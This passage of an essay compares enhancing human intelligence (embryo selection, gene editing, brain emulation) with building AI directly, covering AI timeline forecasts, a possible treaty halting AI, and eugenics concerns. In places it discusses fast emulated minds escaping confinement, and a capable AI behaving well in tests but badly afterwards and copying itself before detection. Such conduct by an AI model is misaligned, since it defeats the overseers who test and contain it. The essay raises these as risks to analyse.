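An emulation would begin with a particular person's memories and values, so it might start out more human than any other software, depending on how accurate the copy is. Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift is much more likely with emulation than with genetic methods. Deep brain structures are especially important for emotions and values, and their physiology varies more than the cortex's, so they would take more work to model. Engineers would fill many gaps with whatever made the simulation work, and a simulation could reason well while its emotions were subtly wrong.

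Even a perfect digital copy of a person's mind would escape the usual limits on a tyrant. With enough computers to run 100,000 copies at 100 times normal speed, one person could have ten million years of thinking done every year. The copies wouldn't age, and they would start with the same aims, but they might not stay loyal. After months of separate experience they could compete for computing power, and if the original person saw every rival as an enemy, the copies might soon see one another that way.

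Copies of one person would also be poor at catching each other's mistakes. If a proposal approved by one reviewer has an 8 per cent chance of working, it still has an 8 per cent chance after 1,000 fresh copies of that reviewer approve it. An institution full of copies could look careful while relying on one person's judgement.

Speed would also make a superhuman mind hard to confine, as Vinge argued in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being shut in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, they could surely find a way out. At that speed, a week outside gives the prisoner about 19,000 years to think. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

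An emulation's mind could change greatly even if nobody edited it. Running at 100 times normal speed, it would go through 1,000 years of experience in ten years. Nobody knows what that would do to a human mind, since no one is known to have lived much past 120. Vinge thought a mind with fixed abilities would eventually resemble a repeating tape loop, so a mind that lived indefinitely would have to grow. He wondered how much fellow feeling it could then have for the person it had once been.

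Owners could speed up the drift. A company could run many slightly altered versions of a worker and copy only the ones that worked hardest and complained least. After many rounds, the remaining versions might have lost much of the original's conscience. The company would also largely control them, because it could delete or restart them. If they remained obedient, the danger to everyone else would come from the company's owners.

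### Brain-like AI that copies nobody

Emulation research could produce a dangerous mind before it could copy a person. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that years before a technology could scan a whole brain accurately, it would produce very detailed pictures of the brain's circuits, which researchers would be trying to understand all along. A faithful simulation would also need much more computing power than the brain provides, because it has to reproduce the brain's biology as well as its thinking. He expected that by the time the scanning and computing power were available, somebody would already have what they needed to build an AI.

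Researchers might map part of the cortex and work out the general method by which it learns. Developers could then write a simpler program that uses this method and train it on whatever data they have. They wouldn't need anyone's memories, and they might leave out the deeper brain structures that give people hunger, fear and affection, because those do little for the program's performance. The program would learn somewhat as a human does but wouldn't have any particular person's values. Its resemblance to a brain might even make it more dangerous, by leading people to trust it as they would a person.

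In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 counting overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. They describe the report as primarily technical and explicitly leave out ethical and social questions, so it is little help in judging this risk. They also note that each person in such a small community can profoundly shape what happens. That should make it easier to agree on precautions, such as when to withhold a discovery that would mainly help AI developers.

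The most advanced brain emulation work is still on flies. The start-up Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body that shows several behaviours, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, 560 times as many as the fly emulation, and a human brain has over 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain.

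Researchers have since mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, and members of the public soon used the data to make videos of a virtual fly playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) writes that "we have not uploaded flies". He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

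Larger brains will take longer to emulate. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can now record up to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago. At that rate, going from a million neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain would take about 60 years. This is a rough estimate, since emulation may not require recording every neuron and progress could speed up. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* says that modelling the human brain remains out of reach.

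AI developers can already work from a fly's brain instead of waiting for a human one. The new fly map is openly available, and they can turn its roughly 166,700 neurons into a network, rewire it and compare it with artificial designs (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). So the first part of the indirect path is already open, though it hasn't led to anything alarming yet. Today's most capable AI systems came from training large artificial networks on huge amounts of data, without a detailed map of any brain, and the fly project itself used AI to help reconstruct the neurons. Emulation research would add most to the danger if ordinary AI methods stalled and the missing idea came from studying the brain.

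### When the description fits

The worst that embryo selection is likely to produce in its first few generations is a clever tyrant or a powerful, self-assured elite, not an "unfriendly superintelligence". Such a tyrant or elite could do terrible harm, but people have some experience of resisting both, and both would still have the usual weaknesses of human rulers.

Heavily edited people are a borderline case of unfriendly superintelligence. Someone well beyond any previous human in most kinds of thinking might count as superintelligent, and Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to doubt that their emotions would be normal. But they would still have one body, one lifetime and a need for allies. A person with an implant would fit the term once the implant did most of the thinking and pursued its own goals, but by then the term would mainly describe the implant.

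Emulation is the first method that could turn enhanced humans into an unfriendly superintelligence. Speed alone wouldn't be enough. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight in a thousand years, however fast it ran, and a fast copy of an average person might likewise never match Einstein in physics. But thousands of fast copies of people with exceptional and varied talents could together outthink any existing institution. If they were ruthless from the start, or became so through editing or drift, they would effectively be an unfriendly superintelligence for everyone else.

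## Enhancing people compared with building AI directly

People would still be building AI even if they rejected enhancement. Step 6, the claim that enhancement makes unfriendly superintelligence more likely, therefore depends on how enhancing people compares with building AI directly as a route to greater intelligence, and on which route achieves it first.

### How the two routes differ

The table compares AI with genetic enhancement, which has better evidence behind it than other ways of making people much cleverer.

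| Question | Genetic enhancement | AI |
|---|---|---|
| How long does one round of improvement take? | About 25 years, if enhanced people are to design the next round | Months |
| How easily can people copy a success? | They can't: each person needs a childhood and an education | In minutes, given enough chips |
| How well do people understand the mind's values? | Fairly well, from long experience of human nature | Poorly, because developers can't reliably check what training has produced |
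| Can people notice and correct mistakes? | Slowly, and mostly only for the next children | Quickly, unless the AI can hide them or resist |
| Who must agree to stop? | Parents and clinics in many countries | At present, a few companies and governments |
| Who bears the harm? | Mainly the children and their families | Potentially everyone |

An AI company that releases three major models a year would release 75 in the 25 years a selected child takes to become a researcher. Emulation is more like AI than human enhancement, because it would also be software that people could copy and speed up. An accurate emulation would have human values, which would be its main advantage over other AI.

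Slow progress gives people more chance to notice mistakes, though they may need to observe many children first. If none of the first 300 enhanced children had a particular serious illness, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 children without the illness. AI developers can run thousands of tests in an afternoon and retrain a model that fails. But a capable AI might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, and it might copy itself before anyone noticed.

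AI development is currently easier to stop than human enhancement. The most advanced models need huge numbers of scarce chips, so an agreement among a few companies and governments could halt most of the work. An agreement on embryo selection would have to cover thousands of fertility clinics. This difference will disappear if developers find ways to build dangerous AI systems with less computing power.

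A failed enhancement would be terrible for the families concerned but would not affect most people. AI researchers see a much wider danger in their own field. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024. Respondents gave an average chance of about 18 per cent, and a median of 10 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events, so the figures are better evidence of widespread worry than of the true risk.

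Genetic enhancement therefore looks safer on most of these questions, but it lowers the risk only if people choose it instead of building AI directly, or if it changes how they build AI. Bostrom hoped for the second effect in an interview quoted in Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter*. He suggested that smarter people would progress more by insight and less by trial and error, which might help them foresee hazards, and that the builders of any superintelligence should be as competent as possible. This would require the smarter people to grow up before others build superintelligence.

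### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its forecasts sharply this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder". By that he meant the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, the group brought its dates forward only slightly.

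On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

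Their main reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

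This argument relies heavily on one estimate. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical speed was plausible, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the report. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that people should expect AI sooner, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI copes with much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

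Other forecasters expect a longer wait. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Metaculus's main AGI question requires one system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test and assemble a model car. In late July, the site's list of questions showed a median forecast of October 2032.

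The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that, under the panel's definition, AGI must beat professionals in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction.

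The last column below gives the age that a child born in 2027 would have reached.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Median or likely date | Child's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers more useful than the best human ones | 2027 | Under 1 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | General AI | 2033 | 6 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | 15 |
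| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 | 23 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | 71 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey, and the 56-year gap between them suggests that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. None of these events is quite the arrival of superintelligence, which might follow within months or take many more years.

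Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* notes that in 1996 Yudkowsky expected computers to overtake people in 2021. More recently, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt the 2050 date, though progress may not be as fast over the next 18 months.

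### If AI arrives within five years

A child conceived now would be four at the end of 2031, and the oldest child chosen using a polygenic score would be about 11. Genetic enhancement couldn't supply any researchers to either side by then, so it would barely change the risk. Fear of a rival's enhanced children might push a government to hurry its AI programme, but a government that expected AI in five years would already have stronger reasons to hurry.

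Methods of enhancing adults could matter in principle, but a company would have to invent an implant that improved reasoning, test it and train the first users in AI research, all within five years. Nobody has yet shown that such an implant is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement would come too late, and write on the If Anyone Builds It website that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. Even if relatively weak AI helped doctors enhance people well past Einstein's level, they expect that those people would still fail to design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of a race. They conclude that enhancement can't run alongside AI development. They object to relying on enhancement but don't claim that it would make the race more dangerous.

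Someone who expects AI this soon has little reason to support or oppose embryo selection because of AI. The effects of embryo selection on health and fairness would matter more.

### If AI arrives around 2050

Children conceived in the next few years would be starting their careers, but present methods are too weak for these children to make much difference. Suppose that parents selected 100,000 children for a gain of 6 IQ points each. About 466 of them would have an IQ above 145, compared with 135 without selection. That would add about 330 such people to a world that already has millions. With a gain of 30 points, nearly 16,000 would be above that level, enough to transform a small field such as alignment.

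Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a substantial chance that people will have time for strong enhancement. In a discussion of his second essay, he guessed that $200 million to $1 billion of research could plausibly make strong enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. The first children would then reach 25 between about 2057 and 2062.

He was answering a reader who said that enhancement would very clearly be slower than superintelligence. The reader expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence one to ten years later, so within 30 years. The reader thought strong enhancement might take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see a slightly modified generation grow up healthy before trying anything bolder. The reader later softened "very clearly" to "quite likely" and called the 50 years a wild guess. But the caution it assumes in doctors is reasonable, and Benson-Tilsen's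 shorter estimate covers only the time until the technique works, which may be well before most doctors would be willing to use it.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if it will probably come too late. Nobody knows when AI will arrive, and having enhanced people ten years sooner would matter if AI arrived during those ten years. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, and enhanced researchers would then cut the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, having them ten years sooner would lower the overall risk by 2 points. If they instead made disaster 20 points more likely, it would raise the overall risk by 2 points. The argument therefore gives a reason to think enhancement is more important, but doesn't show whether it helps.

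Enhancement could well do harm if AI still hasn't arrived by the 2040s. A likely explanation for the delay would be that more computing power wasn't enough and developers lacked some important idea. Very clever people are good at finding such ideas, so an enhanced generation could bring AI forward most easily in a world where progress had been slow. They would also arrive with little time left for alignment to catch up. Step 6 is therefore more plausible in this case than if AI arrives within five years, provided that someone develops strong enhancement quickly or finds a method that works in adults.

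### If a treaty halts AI

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the leading AI companies first and then give enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment. As of mid-November 2026, no treaty for such a shutdown exists, but more people are asking for a halt. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, because he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

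The halt would have to last a long time. Suppose that strong enhancement takes ten years to develop, the children take 25 years to grow up and their research takes another 15. The treaty's chance of surviving depends on how likely it is to fail in any one year:

| Yearly chance of failure | Treaty still in force after 35 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 61% |
| 2% | 49% | 36% |
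| 5% | 17% | 8% |

Enhancement could make the treaty more likely to fail once the children grew up, since some of them might discover how to build dangerous AI without a large data centre. If enhancement raised the yearly chance of failure from 1 to 3 per cent for the last 15 of 50 years, the treaty's chance of lasting all 50 would fall from 61 to 45 per cent.

Whether enhancement is worth the extra danger depends on what ordinary researchers could achieve in the same 50 years. Anyone who thinks they would probably solve alignment unaided has good reason to avoid that danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is beyond people at present levels of intelligence. On their view, an unenhanced world's treaty would almost certainly fail eventually, because even a 1 per cent yearly risk becomes a near certainty over several centuries. Enhancement would then lower the risk by giving people a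 way to solve alignment before the treaty failed.

The Truthdig article calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence. It agrees that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but questions whether anyone could ever control one. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares keeping a self-rewriting system permanently safe to building a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, enhanced researchers would have no solution to find and could only make the ban harder to enforce. But no law rules out a safe superintelligence in the way that well-tested laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

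Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, but they are very unsure that it would work and say that people who oppose it can still join them in stopping AI. Postponing the argument over enhancement makes a treaty easier to agree on. But if research on strong enhancement began only after the treaty, the 35-year wait would start then too.

### Whether human geniuses would make AI unnecessary

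In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen hopes that millions of human geniuses would reduce the demand for AI. A critic replied that developers are building AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and more controllable than any human genius and to arrive much sooner, not because they fear a shortage of clever people.

The critic seems right about companies. A business that could run an AI researcher day and night for less than a person's salary would keep doing so even if more brilliant graduates were looking for work. Enhanced people might even make AI more profitable by finding new uses for it.

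Benson-Tilsen answers that enhancing people would weaken one justification for building AI. A company asked to stop can say that a competitor would carry on. That excuse doesn't work against a worldwide ban, so opponents of a ban say instead that the world needs AI to cure cancer. That argument would persuade fewer voters if human geniuses were visibly making progress on cancer. His claim is therefore more useful for keeping a treaty in force than for ending a race. But if existing AI finds the cures before the geniuses grow up, the public may conclude that the world does need AI.

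More speculatively, he suspects that some clever children are so miserable at school that they lose faith in society, and that some of them are later drawn to developing AI as a way to change the world without anyone's permission. He doesn't know how common this is and says it could be 4 per cent or 40. If there were many more clever children, they might find friends and prefer to do science together, but they might equally form AI companies, as clever friends have done before.

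### AI as a tool for enhancement, or as the first step

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that carefully targeted AI could speed up research on the biology of enhancement. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a precedent. It has saved biologists years of laboratory work, though it cannot plan or pursue goals. Similar systems might improve polygenic scores or find safer ways to make eggs from body cells.

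But AI can't shorten childhood, so cutting the development of strong enhancement from ten years to two would reduce the total wait only from 35 years to 27. Methods that enhance adults would benefit much more, because their users would need only a few years of training. But developing those methods would probably require a more capable AI, since someone would have to understand how the brain reasons, and an AI able to work that out might itself be dangerous. A treaty would have to permit systems like those used for protein folding while forbidding any that could do neuroscience unaided, and officials might struggle to distinguish the two.

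Another of Benson-Tilsen's readers proposed building a safe, aligned AI first, which would then help people enhance themselves more quickly and safely than they could alone. This is attractive if today's researchers can solve alignment, because nobody would have to wait for a generation to grow up. Otherwise, the plan depends on a solution to the problem that enhancement was meant to solve.

Some invented figures make the choice clearer. Suppose that careful developers would succeed in aligning a superintelligence with probability 50 per cent today, or 80 per cent after enhancement, and that reckless ones would succeed with probability 20 per cent. Let w be the chance that reckless developers get there first while the careful ones wait. The chance of a good outcome from waiting is then

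0.8(1 − w) + 0.2w = 0.8 − 0.6w,

which is better than 50 per cent only if w is below one half. If careful developers had just a 30 per cent chance today, waiting would be better as long as w was below about 83 per cent. Without a treaty, the chance that nobody reckless builds a superintelligence during a 35-year wait looks very small. "Enhance first" therefore makes sense mainly as a plan for a world that has already stopped.

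### Consent, inequality and eugenics

An embryo can't agree to selection or editing, but children never consent to their genes or to their parents' choice of partner either. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a further difficulty, the non-identity problem. Without selection, the parents would probably have had a different child, so a selected child with a life worth living can't easily claim that selection made them worse off. Editing is harder to defend because it exposes a particular embryo to risks it could have avoided.

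The objection becomes stronger if adults create children in order to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", and such children might grow up under enormous pressure to save the world. Benson-Tilsen rightly says that enhanced children can and should do what they want, but this means a programme couldn't count on many of them choosing to work on alignment. Enhancing adult volunteers would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to do it.

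AI development also has a consent problem. If the researchers who estimate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe are roughly right, a few companies are imposing that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Rejecting enhancement would therefore still leave people exposed to risks they hadn't chosen, though this doesn't excuse experiments on children.

Inequality is a more practical worry. One of Benson-Tilsen's critics expects the main users to be rich, driven parents, whose children will hear from birth that they are superior. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the first users will be rich but expects prices to fall. A rich country could widen access sooner by covering the cost. If IVF and selection cost $20,000 per birth, providing them for all of America's roughly 3.6 million births a year would cost about $72 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of federal spending. Many couples would still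 refuse a demanding medical procedure they didn't need, and poorer countries couldn't afford to offer it. The scores would also have to work equally well for people of every ancestry, which they don't at present.

A reader suggested subsidizing cognitive enhancement for people who also accept a moral enhancement, if one existed. This condition would affect only people who needed the money. The rich could pay for cognitive enhancement themselves and skip the moral one, even though others have most reason to fear a rich person with bad intentions.

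In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws meant to improve the population, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 before it began murdering disabled people. Defenders of embryo selection say it differs because those governments used force, whereas parents today choose for themselves. This difference is important, but voluntary choices can also do harm. If most parents select for intelligence, others may regard the existence of people with learning disabilities as somebody's mistake, and people with these disabilities may lose support as their numbers fall.

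Truthdig accuses Yudkowsky of a more extreme "digital eugenics", in which superior artificial beings eventually replace humanity. It quotes him as saying that in a future where parents could have an enhanced child, an ordinary one would be like a "very crippled child". The remark is offensive, and it gives the public a fair reason to ask who would lead an enhancement programme and what they would want from it. But someone can support raising IQ by a few dozen points without wanting to replace anybody, so the accusation is much stronger against Yudkowsky's distant hopes than against embryo selection.

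Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the ethical problems have to be weighed against letting superintelligence kill everyone, and that modest enhancement isn't a drastic measure. This is a reasonable argument for permitting voluntary enhancement, but it is dangerous as a general rule because almost any abuse looks small beside extinction. The governments that sterilised people also claimed to be protecting the future of the population. A government convinced that survival depended on cleverer children could use the same reasoning to pressure couples into selection, so a law that allowed enhancement would also need to protect the right to refuse it.
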